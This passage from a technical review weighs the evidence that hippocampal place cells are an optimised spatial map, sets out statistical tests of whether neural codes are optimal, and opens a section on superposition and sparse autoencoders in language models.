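The researchers also knew what grid cells look like when they chose these objectives. Schaeffer and colleagues think trained networks should have to predict something new, as the older hand-built circuit models did. Those models predicted that grid cells would keep the same relationships to one another across environments and behavioural states, which later recordings confirmed.

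## Are place cells a purpose-built map of space?

Most of the networks that developed lattices were trained to reproduce simplified place cells, each with one round firing field. Real place cells look like this only when the animal is in a small box. In larger spaces, many of them have several fields of different sizes, in no obvious order. Some researchers now think that mostly random connections could produce such a map, and others doubt that place cells are a special kind of cell.

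### How many fields does a cell have?

In *Large environments reveal the statistical structure governing hippocampal representations*, Rich, Liaw and Lee (2014) recorded 253 cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, while five rats explored a track they had never seen. The researchers extended the track in stages from 3 metres to 48. On each new section, cells that already had place fields formed more, and some silent cells formed their first.

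Each cell's fields seemed to fall at random. None of the 61 cells with at least six fields deviated significantly from a Poisson process, in which a new field is equally likely anywhere on the track, wherever the cell's other fields are. The locations of one cell's fields also didn't help to predict the locations of another's.

However, the cells differed greatly in how many fields they formed. Rich and colleagues therefore gave each cell its own rate of fields per metre, $\rho$, drawn from a gamma distribution, which here means many low rates and a few high ones. Averaged over the cells, the probability of having no field on a track of length $L$ is

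$$P_0(L) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho L}\, g(\rho)\, d\rho = (1+\beta L)^{-r}.$$

The model has only two parameters. The published fit corresponds to $r = 0.57$ and $\beta \approx 0.128$ per metre, with an average of 3.5 fields per cell on the full track. The table compares this model with one in which every cell has the same rate.

| Track length | Cells with a field, equal rates | Cells with a field, unequal rates |
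|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20% | 17% |
| 10 m | 52% | 37% |
| 48 m | 97% | 67% |
| 500 m | 100% | 91% |

Rich and colleagues observed about 65 per cent at 48 metres, so the equal-rate model fails badly. Some of the silent cells formed fields when the rats later explored a second new environment.

Unequal rates could help the brain tell large environments apart by which cells are active. If every cell had the same rate, a large enough environment would activate all of them. With unequal rates, some cells stay silent even in places as large as a wild rat's range. But Rich and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates would be best for giving each location a unique combination of active cells. They suggested the benefits of unequal rates after fitting the model, so those benefits don't show that selection favoured the inequality.

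The inequality may also arise simply because some cells are more excitable and so fire in more places. Cells that fired more during sleep, before the rat had seen the track, later tended to form more fields (a correlation of 0.45). A rich-get-richer process, in which each field makes the cell more likely to form another, would produce the same distribution of field counts, but wouldn't explain the correlation with firing during earlier sleep.

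### Small fields near walls

Fields were equally dense everywhere on the long track, but not in open boxes. Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded 629 place cells in five rats that foraged in four boxes of the same shape, the largest 3.5 by 2.5 metres. Fields became larger and fewer with distance from the walls. A field's width in a given direction depended on the distance to the wall in that direction, so a field close to one long wall could be narrow across the box and wide along its length.

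The two effects cancelled, so at every distance from the wall about 15 per cent of the cells were active and the average rate was about 0.52 spikes per second. The average number of fields covering a point is their density times their average area. For example, four fields per square metre, each with an area of 0.5 square metres, give the same coverage as two fields per square metre, each with an area of 1 square metre.

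The overall amount of activity was constant, but the set of active cells changed faster near walls. Tanni and colleagues rebuilt the largest box in virtual reality and calculated how much the rat's view changed with each centimetre it moved. This change correlated with the change in place cell activity (0.60), more strongly than running speed, turning or distance to the walls did. The correlation was still 0.51 after they accounted for these variables.

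An efficient coding theorist can read this as a code matched to its input. Let $V(x)$ be the list of brightness values that the rat sees at position $x$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. The best possible estimate of position from a single view then has a typical error of about

$$\delta(x) = \frac{\sigma}{|dV/dx|}.$$

The square of $1/\delta$ is called the Fisher information. If the view changes twice as fast near a wall as in the middle, vision can locate the rat twice as precisely there. Fields much narrower than this limit would waste cells on precision that vision can't provide, and much wider ones would lose available precision. Tanni and colleagues argue that if place cells transmit as much information as vision allows, field width should be inversely proportional to the rate of visual change.

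But the same correlation would appear without any optimisation. If a cell's firing $r$ depends smoothly on the view, then $dr/dx$ is the cell's sensitivity to the view multiplied by $dV/dx$, so its firing will tend to change faster wherever the view does. The exact balance between size and density is harder to explain without optimisation. Tanni and colleagues suggest that it comes from limits on energy or blood flow, or from the need to keep excitation and inhibition balanced. Only the limits on energy or blood flow would make it a matter of economy. Vision also can't fully explain place cells, because they keep firing in darkness and exist in rodents that were born blind.

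### Fields from a random function

Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, propose that irregular fields are what one should expect if the connections to CA1 are mostly random. The model works as follows:

1. A CA1 cell receives signals from many input cells, each of which is active in some part of the environment.
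2. The strengths of the connections are random. The summed input is then a random smooth function of position, called a Gaussian process, whose values at any set of places jointly follow a bell curve.
3. The cell fires only where the sum exceeds a threshold.
4. Each separate region above the threshold is a place field.

Suppose the inputs along a track are bumps of width $\sigma$ and the threshold is $\theta$ standard deviations above the mean. According to the derivation in Mainali's *Mathematical properties of Gaussian process neural code* (2024), the average number of fields per metre is

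$$\mu = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt2\,\sigma}\, e^{-\theta^2/2}.$$

The average length of a field is the share of the track above the threshold divided by $\mu$. For inputs with $\sigma = 20$ centimetres, this gives:

| Threshold $\theta$ | Share of track above it | Fields per 100 m | Average field | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 34 | 47 cm | 2.5 m |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 18 | 37 cm | 5.1 m |
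| 2 | 2.3% | 8 | 30 cm | 12.8 m |

With a threshold of 2, about one cell in ten has a field on a one-metre track, and hardly any have two. On a track of 50 or 100 metres, the same cells would each have several. So the classical place cell could have a single field only because the box is small.

When the gaps are much longer than the fields, each field is nearly independent of the last, and the positions approach the Poisson pattern that Rich and colleagues found. Cells with the same threshold would all have the same expected number of fields, so a shared threshold doesn't explain the unequal rates. Modest differences in threshold might, since raising it from 1 to 2 standard deviations removes more than three-quarters of the fields.

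The model also predicts the fields' shapes and sizes. Just above a high threshold, a smooth random function looks like the tip of a parabola, so a field twice as wide should be about four times as tall. The distribution of sizes depends on the number of dimensions in the environment. Very short fields should be rare on a track, but on an open floor, field areas should follow an exponential distribution, with the smallest fields the most common.

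Mainali and colleagues tested the model's predictions about the shapes of place fields, the regions where a place cell fires, and about their topology, or how those regions are connected. They used existing recordings from bats, mice and rats in one, two and three dimensions, and report that the predictions held in both small and large environments. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between a few example cells, because the recordings were not made with the model in mind and the model has few adjustable parameters.

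A wide range of field sizes also needs no special mechanism. Eliav (2021) describes bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel. Single cells had fields of very different sizes, and sizes ranged from about 0.6 to 32 metres across all cells. In the high-threshold approximation, the longest of 500 fields would typically be more than 50 times as long as the shortest. The approximation is rough at these extremes, but it gives about the observed range.

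However, the model's inputs already depend on position, so random connections explain how the fields are arranged but not why the hippocampus receives spatial information. The simple version also assumes that inputs cover the space evenly, so it would not produce the smaller fields that Tanni and colleagues found near walls. A good fit also doesn't establish how the cells are wired, because other processes could produce the same statistics. For example, *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* describes a network whose cells belong to random, overlapping clusters. The network produced fields broadly similar to those of rats on their first visit to a track, without learning anything about a particular environment.

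### Random codes can be efficient

Orientation tuning that arises from chance wiring in the visual cortex can be useful, and so can a random code for position. Eliav reports that the bats' code, in which each cell has multiple fields of different sizes, strongly outperforms codes with one field per cell.

Mainali's derivation shows why, for a simplified code without the threshold. Each of $N$ cells has its own random function of position, and the brain picks the position whose expected activity is closest to the noisy activity it receives. Small errors occur because neighbouring positions have similar activity. Large errors occur when noise makes the activity resemble that of a distant place. If the functions have variance $r_0$ and the noise has variance $\eta^2$, the probability of confusing two particular distant places falls roughly as

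$$\left(1+\frac{r_0}{2\eta^2}\right)^{-N/2}.$$

When $r_0 = 2\eta^2$, every two additional cells halve this probability, so 20 more cells reduce it about a thousandfold. If each cell instead had a single field marking one stretch of track, most of those 20 cells would be silent in both places and contribute little.

The error also depends on how smooth the functions are. Functions that vary quickly reduce small errors, because a short step changes the activity more. But they also divide the environment into more stretches that the brain could confuse with one another, which makes large errors more likely. An intermediate smoothness minimises the total error, and the best value depends on the number of cells, the noise and the size of the environment.

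Selection could therefore favour a particular input width or threshold height while leaving the individual connections to chance. In the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Brain's Map of Space* (2025), Burak says the researchers believe that the brain "tunes the statistics of these random codewords" to represent large environments efficiently. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the random model's success doesn't directly support it. The model takes the smoothness from the data, so it would fit equally well if the smoothness were far from the best value.

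### Place cells in networks that look at pictures

A randomly connected artificial network also consists of weighted sums and thresholds. If its input is what an animal sees, and that view changes smoothly as the animal moves, its units should respond more in some places than in others. Luo, Mok and Love (2024) found such units in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, and drew the much stronger conclusion that neuroscientists should stop classifying cells by what they seem to represent.

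Researchers built a virtual laboratory with a square area in which a simulated animal could stand at 289 positions in a 17-by-17 grid. At each position it looked in 24 directions, 15 degrees apart. They passed every view through networks trained to recognise objects, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and through copies with random weights. None of the networks had learned anything about navigation.

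Luo and colleagues then classified the units with criteria adapted from research on spatial cells:

- **Place cells** had at least one field that covered between 10 pixels of the activity map and half of the floor.
- **Head-direction cells**, which in animals fire when the head points a certain way, had to respond unequally to the 24 directions. The measure treats the average response in each direction as an arrow and averages the arrows.
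- **Border cells** had to be sufficiently more active within three positions of one of the walls than in the centre.

Many units in both the trained and untrained networks met these criteria, and most of the tuned units met more than one. Linear decoders could also estimate the animal's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall much better than chance, even when fitted on only 30 per cent of the positions and tested on the rest.

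Luo and colleagues removed the units with the strongest place, direction or border tuning and fitted new decoders to the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even when they removed a large share of the units. Removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, but the remaining units still carried some spatial information.

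This robustness is expected in a large population. If 1,000 units each provide an equally noisy, independent estimate of position, the error of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1000}$, and removing any 300 of them increases it by only about 20 per cent. The removal experiment thus shows that the well-tuned units aren't the only ones with spatial information, but not which units a later stage would use, because these networks have no later stage that uses position.

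The experiment does show that a cell can pass a standard test for a place cell without belonging to a navigation system. Researchers also disagree about the tests. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021) report in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* that there is no common standard for identifying place cells from calcium imaging, which tracks a cell's activity through changes in its calcium. Talpir, Sheintuch and colleagues note in *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells* that estimates of the share of place cells range from 20 to 90 per cent of recorded cells. They compared the recordings with simulated data and reached the conclusion in their title. If they are right, place cells aren't a distinct subset of the active cells, but that wouldn't make spatial tuning unimportant.

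### Is an untrained network a fair comparison?

The journal *eLife* published Luo and colleagues' paper, *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, with an assessment in which *eLife* called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The reviewers explain why in their public reviews.

One reviewer argued that the units are poor imitations of real spatial cells. Most place-tuned units also depended strongly on the direction of view, unlike many hippocampal cells. The examples without this dependence were more weakly tuned than real place cells. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, an animal's head-direction cells all rotate their preferred directions together, including those that fire most when the animal faces away from the landmark. Units that each respond to their own visual features would not be expected to rotate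 together in this way.

Another reviewer pointed out that place and head-direction cells persist in darkness, when a purely visual network would have no useful input. The virtual room might also have made the task unusually easy, since its walls had distinctive patterns and the networks received sharper images than rodents see. The study also didn't report any grid cells, which fire in a lattice that repeats across a featureless floor and is much harder to mistake for a response to the view.

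The reviewers also objected to decoding as a measure of spatial ability. An outside observer can decode position from almost any large population of units whose activity varies with position, but that doesn't show that an animal could use the activity to navigate. A better test would be to have a network navigate, then remove its place-like units and see whether it still can. One reviewer said that fitting the decoders had in effect made the networks spatial. That objection is weaker, because only the decoders were trained on position and the networks' weights stayed fixed.

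Luo and colleagues replied that they had never meant to model the brain. They used their networks as null models, which lack the supposed function and so show how much of a finding would appear without it. Researchers who study language models use untrained models in a similar way. Luo and colleagues also said that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience, and promised further tests with blurred images and altered rooms.

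The reply answers the complaint that the networks don't reproduce everything about the hippocampus, because a null model doesn't have to. But using the networks as a null model also limits what the experiment can show. If real place cells carried no more spatial information than units in an untrained network, and were no more stable when the view changed, the usual evidence for a spatial system would be weak. Luo and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Other researchers have tested real cells in darkness or with moved landmarks, and found that they respond in ways that a network driven only by the current view would not.

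### Stimulating and silencing place cells

The case that place cells are a purpose-built map of space rests partly on their tuning and partly on experiments in which researchers changed the cells' activity and watched what the animals did. One reviewer complained that Luo and colleagues had ignored those experiments.

In a 2015 study, De Lavilléon and colleagues first found where a place cell fired while each mouse explored. Then, while the mouse slept, they stimulated a reward pathway in its brain whenever that cell fired. After waking, the mice headed for the cell's place field, although they had never received the reward there. The cell's activity must have been linked to the place in a way that the rest of the brain could use.

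In 2020, Robinson and colleagues used light to activate chosen place cells in mice running along a virtual corridor for a reward. Stimulating a small number of cells that normally fired near the reward was enough to make the mice lick elsewhere in the corridor, as they usually did at the reward site. These experiments provide causal evidence, which a decoder can't, that later stages use place cell activity to guide behaviour.

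Evidence from silencing experiments is more mixed. In 2016, Trouche and colleagues silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active in an enclosure where mice had received cocaine. The mice lost their preference for the enclosure, so those cells had mattered for the memory. But previously quiet cells became active and formed an alternative map of the same place. Other cells can therefore replace particular place cells in mapping a location, which is consistent with the hippocampus having a large reserve of silent cells.

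Luo and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring areas doesn't consistently cause specific problems with navigation. This is evidence against the idea that the brain relies only on place cells to navigate. It doesn't show that they are unnecessary, since an animal can often reach a goal by following a familiar route or heading for a landmark.

None of this shows what place cells evolved for. An animal could use their activity to find a reward even if the hippocampus evolved for something broader.

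### Memories of similar experiences

The human hippocampus is best known for its role in remembering facts and events. Benna and Fusi (2021) propose in *Place cells may simply be memory cells* that the hippocampus compresses experiences to store more of them, and that place cells result from this compression.

Experiences in the same place have a lot in common, so storing each one in full would be wasteful. Suppose an animal has 100 experiences in each of ten places. Each experience consists of 1,000 yes-or-no details, and each detail has a 10 per cent chance of differing from what is typical of the place. Storing all 1,000 experiences separately takes 1,000,000 bits. The brain could instead store a typical pattern for each place once, which takes 10,000 bits. For each experience, it would then need to store only the place (3.3 bits) and which details were unusual (about 469 bits). The total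 is about 482,000 bits, less than half as much.

In such a code, the activity of a cell that signals which typical pattern applies depends only on the animal's location. An experimenter would call it a place cell, although the code contains no coordinates and calculates no routes. Benna and Fusi trained a simple network to compress simulated sensory experiences into sparse activity, and it developed cells with place fields, much as sparse coding networks develop oriented fields from photographs.

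This is also an efficient coding theory, but the scarce resource is memory and the input is the animal's whole experience. Natural selection would have favoured compression, which would produce place fields when location explains most of what experiences have in common. In other situations, the cells should represent something else. Tanni and colleagues mention evidence that place cells can also represent time and abstract variables, which is easier to explain if the hippocampus isn't only a map.

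The stimulation experiments fit both accounts, because a memory of a reward can lead a mouse to a place just as a map can. The accounts differ more clearly on why a cell's firing at the same place changes. Benna and Fusi predict that a place cell's response fluctuates with the animal's recent experiences and carries information about them, whereas in a pure map these fluctuations would be noise. In Tanni and colleagues' smallest box, the firing maps were fairly stable but not identical. A cell's map correlated 0.61 on average between the two halves of a visit, and 0.51 between the first visit and a return at the end of the session. Telling memory from noise would require checking whether the differences can be used to infer what the rat had been doing in the meantime.

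## How can one test whether a neural code is optimised?

Chance wiring, learning rules and several different objectives can all produce similar tuning. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, calls this a hard inverse problem, because researchers want to know what evolution selected for but can only observe the present system. They usually propose an objective, calculate the parameters that would serve it best, and compare these with the real ones. A resemblance judged by eye is weak evidence. Four methods can make the comparison more demanding, and all of them also work for artificial networks.

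### Measure the distance from the optimum

No real cell sits exactly at a theoretical optimum, so one has to decide how close is close enough. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, ask whether a system does better than one with randomly chosen parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function $U(\theta)$, which scores how well the system would do its supposed job with parameters $\theta$.
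2. Define a family of probability distributions over the parameters, $P(\theta \mid \beta) = e^{\beta U(\theta)}/Z(\beta)$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta = 0$, all parameter values are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best ones. For any given average utility, this is the most random distribution possible.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded data are for each value of $\beta$.
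4. Compare the best $\beta$ with $\beta = 0$. If the data are much more probable under the best $\beta$, reject the hypothesis of no optimisation.

The best $\beta$ also gives a normalised utility, which is 0 for the average of random parameters and 1 for the optimum.

In an example with one parameter, stimuli are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a cell should fire for those above 0.5. It fires for those above a threshold $\theta$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The cell responds correctly to every stimulus if $\theta = 0.5$, and to half of them if $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Its utility is the fraction of correct responses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives $U = 1 - 2|\theta - 0.5|$.

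| $\beta$ | Average utility | Normalised utility | Thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

Suppose an experimenter finds a cell with a threshold of 0.52. Its utility is 0.96, and only 4 per cent of random thresholds would do at least as well, so it passes at the usual 5 per cent level. A cell with a threshold of 0.56 would fail, because 12 per cent of random thresholds would do at least as well. Ten cells with utilities of 0.8 would each fail alone, but together they are strong evidence of optimisation, because ten random thresholds would average at least 0.8 only about 3 times in 10,000. The best $\beta$ for these ten cells is 4.8, and their normalised utility is 0.6.

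The result depends on which parameter values one considers possible. If the cell's biophysics only allowed thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, 20 per cent of those thresholds would do at least as well as 0.52, and the first cell would fail the test too.

Młynarski and colleagues applied the test to 250 receptive fields from macaque V1, using the sparseness of the response to natural images as the utility. Of these, 204 had higher utility than 95 per cent of a million random filters. The normalised utility was 0.69 for the whole population, 0.94 for one group of 135 cells, 0.52 for another group of 95, and about zero for the remaining 20.

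Random filters are a weak null model, much like untrained networks. A pass shows that a field isn't an arbitrary set of weights. But chance wiring of ON and OFF cells also produces localised fields with light and dark regions, which might also pass. Comparing against these fields would make the test harder. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the tuning saves much, since orientation tuning saved few bits in Eichhorn and colleagues' measurements.

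The test can at least separate some objectives from others. Młynarski and colleagues analysed how 117 ganglion cells in rats respond to light over time. The cells scored 0.85 for predictive coding, in which a cell signals the difference between the current light and a prediction from the recent past. For the alternative objective of transmitting as much as possible about the current light, the best $\beta$ was negative, which means the cells tended to have parameters that serve that objective poorly.

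The score of 0.85 relies on taking each cell's timescale from the data, because the theory alone would favour an impossibly fast cell. The cells scored 0.74 when compared with the best filter without this restriction. The positions of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* scored above 0.9 for keeping connections to muscles and sense organs short, but the researchers had fitted how the penalty grows with distance. They warn that the more flexible the utility function is, the easier it is to claim optimality.

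A low score means the parameters serve this objective poorly under the assumed constraints. The system may have a different objective, or its cells may complement one another and be optimal only as a population.

### Change the input

If a code is adapted to its input, a different input should lead to different tuning, and the theory should predict the difference. Sometimes the input differs within a single retina. Młynarski describes simultaneous recordings by Gupta and colleagues from thousands of ganglion cells. Cells that receive light from the darker, lower part of the visual field had broad, shallow surrounds, and those that receive light from the upper part had sharp ones. The theory of noisy retinal filters predicts this difference, but either evolution or experience could have produced it.

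Experimenters can test the role of experience by raising animals with abnormal vision. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, compared published results from cats with three sparse coding models: ICA, k-means clustering, and a product of experts, which can have more units than inputs. For each condition, they cut 100,000 pairs of patches from 18 stereo photographs and filtered them to imitate what the cats had seen. For a covered eye, for example, they blurred away almost all the detail. The table gives the results for the product of experts. A monocular cell responds only, or almost only, to one eye.

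| Rearing | Cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mostly binocular cells | 17% monocular |
| Stripes of one orientation | More cells prefer that orientation | More units prefer that orientation |
| Horizontal stripes for one eye, vertical for the other | More than half of cells monocular | 31% monocular |
| One eye covered | Almost no response to the covered eye (1 cell of 84 in one study) | No unit prefers the covered eye |
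| Eyes covered in turn | 55% and 91% monocular in two studies | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered most of the time | Both eyes represented, but few binocular cells | Both eyes represented, with fewer binocular units |
| Misaligned eyes | About 80% monocular, none strongly binocular | 2% strongly binocular |

The direction of the change was right in every condition, but when the two eyes saw different orientations, the effect was clearly weaker in the model than in cats. After partial deprivation, the ICA model recovered only weakly, perhaps because it had half as many units as the product of experts. In both striped conditions, Hunt and colleagues had to leave 10 per cent of the images unfiltered, because without normal input the models lost most of their oriented fields. They suggest that these images might stand in for the structure that exists before the eyes open, but they haven't shown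 this. The models also predict that cells preferring vertical edges are more often monocular than those preferring horizontal ones. Hunt and colleagues knew of no one who had observed this in animals or looked for it in detail.

Passing this test shows that the input shapes the tuning, so fixed wiring can't be the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that the code exists to be efficient. Brito and Gerstner's learning rule also produces monocular cells when the two eyes see unrelated images. The network that Benjamin and colleagues retrained on photographs with shifted colours passed much the same test, although nothing in its task required efficiency. If the tuning doesn't change, efficient coding may still be right, because evolution may have fitted the code to the environment of the animal's ancestors.

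Hunt and colleagues propose the more specific experiment of raising animals with sparse noise. Every pixel in this noise varies independently, and most values are small while a few are very large, so the sparsest code has one element per pixel. The models accordingly developed tiny receptive fields, mostly without a preferred orientation, even when half of their input was natural scenes. Noise with the same variance but without the rare large values had much less effect in two of the three models. If animals reacted the same way, that would be good evidence that their cortex is sensitive to sparseness and not only to correlations. But any learning rule that favours rare, strong responses should give a similar result, whether or not sparseness benefits the animal.

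With an artificial network, researchers can change the objective as well as the input, as Schaeffer and colleagues did when they trained thousands of path-integrating networks.

### Predict before measuring

A theorist who already knows the tuning can adjust a model until it fits. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues instead used photographs to predict how easily people would notice patterns in artificial textures of black and white pixels (*Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, 2014).

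They described a texture by the correlations within two-by-two squares of pixels. White pixels have the value +1 and black pixels −1. The statistic for horizontal pairs is the average product of two neighbours. If neighbours match 70 per cent of the time, it is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and in random noise it is 0. There are similar statistics for vertical and diagonal pairs, for three pixels in an L shape, and for all four pixels, making nine in total.

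Hermundstad and colleagues calculated these statistics for up to 249,780 patches from 724 photographs, after whitening each patch and turning it black and white. Horizontal and vertical pairs varied most from patch to patch, followed by diagonal pairs, the four-pixel statistic and the three-pixel ones. They then showed four people textures for 120 milliseconds at a time and asked them to find a target that differed from its background. Each person completed 47,520 trials. Their sensitivity to the statistics followed the same order as the statistics' variability in the photographs.

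The researchers scored the match by treating the two sets of numbers as vectors and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. This score was between 0.987 and 0.999, depending on how they prepared the photographs. When they varied two statistics together, the average score was between 0.953 and 0.977. The only free parameter was a scale factor.

These scores look more impressive than they are, because lists of positive numbers tend to have fairly high cosines. If three statistics had variabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and people were equally sensitive to all of them, the score would still be 0.94. Random reshuffling is a better check, and it almost never produced a match as good as the real one ($p \le 0.0003$).

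People are most sensitive to what varies most, whereas a whitening retina is least sensitive to it. Both can be efficient, depending on the ratio of signal to noise. With a noise power of 1, the gain of the simplified retinal filter rises from 0.19 at a signal power of 0.04 to 0.50 at a power of 1, then falls back to 0.19 at a power of 25. Hermundstad and colleagues argue that textures fall on the rising part of this curve, because the cortex has to estimate each statistic from a limited number of pixels.

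*Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2* treats the human result as support for the assumption that limited input is the main constraint, because we would expect the opposite result if output capacity were the main constraint. But if the result is used to help choose between these assumptions, it is weaker evidence for efficient coding itself.

Later studies did not have this freedom. According to *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* (2022), Teşileanu and colleagues tested more than 300 directions in a 66-dimensional space of textures with three grey levels. Most of the measured thresholds closely matched the predictions.

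Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues (2021), in *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, trained rats to tell textures from random noise. They tested three of the nine statistics, and the rats' sensitivity was highest for horizontal pairs, then four-pixel patterns, then three-pixel ones, as predicted. Even rats that had trained on three-pixel patterns did better with four-pixel ones. The rats' sensitivity scored 0.986 for its match to photographs and 0.990 for its match to human sensitivity, but the $p$-values of 0.07 and 0.05 are weak evidence. With three statistics, the order would be right by chance one time in six.

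The theory also failed to predict how sensitive people are to positive and negative values of the four-pixel statistic. In photographs, the statistic varies two to six times as much on the positive side as on the negative side, but people's sensitivity to the two sides differs by a factor of 1.2 at most. Caramellino and colleagues tested only one side, so we don't know whether rats are also about equally sensitive to both.

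These studies make it unlikely that the match between sensitivity and natural images is a coincidence, but they don't settle the reason for it. Benjamin and colleagues' linear network also becomes sensitive to the most variable components first, simply because gradient descent learns them faster. Caramellino and colleagues suggest raising rats on images with altered statistics, which would show whether the match depends on experience, but not whether it reflects limited capacity or unfinished learning. If a prediction of this kind fails, the objective, the photographs or the assumed noise could be wrong, so a theorist should specify all three beforehand.

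### Check that the theory fixes the tuning

It only makes sense to compare tuning curves with a theory if the theory predicts particular tuning curves. Many theories specify only the population's activity as a whole. Suppose two cells respond to two stimuli, and we rotate their joint activity by about 27 degrees:

| | Original cells 1 and 2 | Rotated cells 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus A | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.89 |
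| Stimulus B | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.00 and 1.12 |

Each cell originally preferred a different stimulus, but now one cell responds only to A and the other to both. The sum of the squared responses to each stimulus is still 1.25. The similarity between the two responses, the sum of the products $1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1$, is still 1. A linear decoder can undo the rotation by rotating its own weights. If the objective depends only on such quantities, the two codes are equally good, and the theory can't predict which one we should find.

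Cells can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and this constraint can remove this freedom. If the original responses had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), every rotation except one that swaps the cells would make some response negative. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington worked out when this happens in general in *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026).

They first show that, in a large family of problems, the objective is convex in the matrix of similarities between responses. The average of two allowed matrices is also allowed, and its loss is no higher than the average of their losses, so a matrix that is best among its neighbours is best overall. The objective is not convex in the responses themselves. Swapping two cells leaves a code equally good, but averaging the original and swapped codes makes both cells identical and loses information.

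Given the best similarity matrix, the remaining question is whether more than one set of tuning curves can produce it. Picture a space with one axis per cell and one point per stimulus. Draw an ellipsoid around the average response, just large enough to touch zero on every cell's axis. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the tuning is unique, apart from relabelling the cells, if two conditions hold for at least one such ellipsoid:

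- The ellipsoid lies entirely inside the convex hull of the responses, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.
- Consider the planes that pass through the origin, where every cell is silent, and have all the responses on one side. The only ones that touch the ellipsoid are those where one of the original cells has zero activity.

For example, suppose each of two cells is either off (0) or on (1), independently and equally often. The four possible responses are the corners of a square, and a circle with radius 0.5 fits inside it. The only lines through the origin that are tangent to this circle are the two axes, so the tuning is unique.

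The reason is that the ellipsoid leaves no slack. Let $\mu$ be the average response and $F$ the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, with diagonal entries $\mu_i^2$. If a rotated cell $k$ has the weights $o_k$, its lowest activity anywhere on the ellipsoid is $o_k\cdot\mu - \sqrt{o_k^{T} F o_k}$, which can't be negative. Squaring and adding up over all the cells gives

$$\sum_k (o_k \cdot \mu)^2 \;\ge\; \sum_k o_k^{T} F o_k.$$

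Both sums equal $\sum_i \mu_i^2$, and a rotation changes neither, so each rotated cell must reach exactly zero on the ellipsoid. By the second condition, only the original cells do.

Place cells whose fields overlap little meet the conditions, but moving the fields closer together can break them. Dorrell and colleagues also applied the theorem to pairs of grid cells from different modules. The tuning was unique unless the frequency of one lattice was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. They conclude that this is why each module has its own cells. At a whole-number ratio, the population would do better with cells that mix the two lattices. The measured ratios average about 1.4 to 1.6, but a few pairs come close to 2, so looking for mixed cells in those pairs would be a good test.

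In some cases, the theory also specifies what the tuning should be. A population can represent a quantity with ON cells alone or with both ON and OFF cells. For a quantity $I$ that is never negative, Dorrell and colleagues calculate that a single channel is best if

$$P(I = 0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle},$$

where the brackets denote averages. If the quantity is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 whenever it isn't zero, the switch comes when it is zero three-sevenths of the time, or about 43 per cent. An experimenter could look for such a switch without having to fit any parameters.

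Passing this test shows that if a code is optimal for the stated objective, its tuning curves follow from that objective and are worth comparing with real ones. It does not show that the code is optimal. If a code fails, several sets of tuning curves may be equally good, and researchers should compare the similarities between responses instead. But even these similarities may be arbitrary without some penalty on activity or weights. Dorrell and colleagues cite a proof by Braun and colleagues that linear networks computing the same function can have completely unrelated similarity matrices.

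The convexity result assumes more neurons than data points, and checking the conditions for uniqueness is often computationally intractable. These conditions are only known to be sufficient, so a code that violates them could still have unique tuning, though Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that they are also necessary. Many layers in artificial networks allow negative activations. Unless something else singles out the individual units, a rotated version of such a layer could work equally well, and the tuning of its units may reveal little about what the network computes.

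## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that an AI model uses?

If a rotated version of a layer can work equally well, its single units may not be the right things to interpret. Language models are networks that predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Many of their units respond to several unrelated things, which is a practical reason for the same doubt. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers now try to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders, whose main idea comes from sparse coding models of the visual cortex.

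### Why units respond to unrelated things

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The first unit's activation changes with all three features. A later unit can still detect feature 1 by using $d_1$ as its weights and ignoring negative sums. The sum is 1 if only feature 1 is active and −0.5 if only feature 2 or only feature 3 is active. But if features 1 and 2 are active together, each appears at half its strength, and if all three are active, they cancel. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

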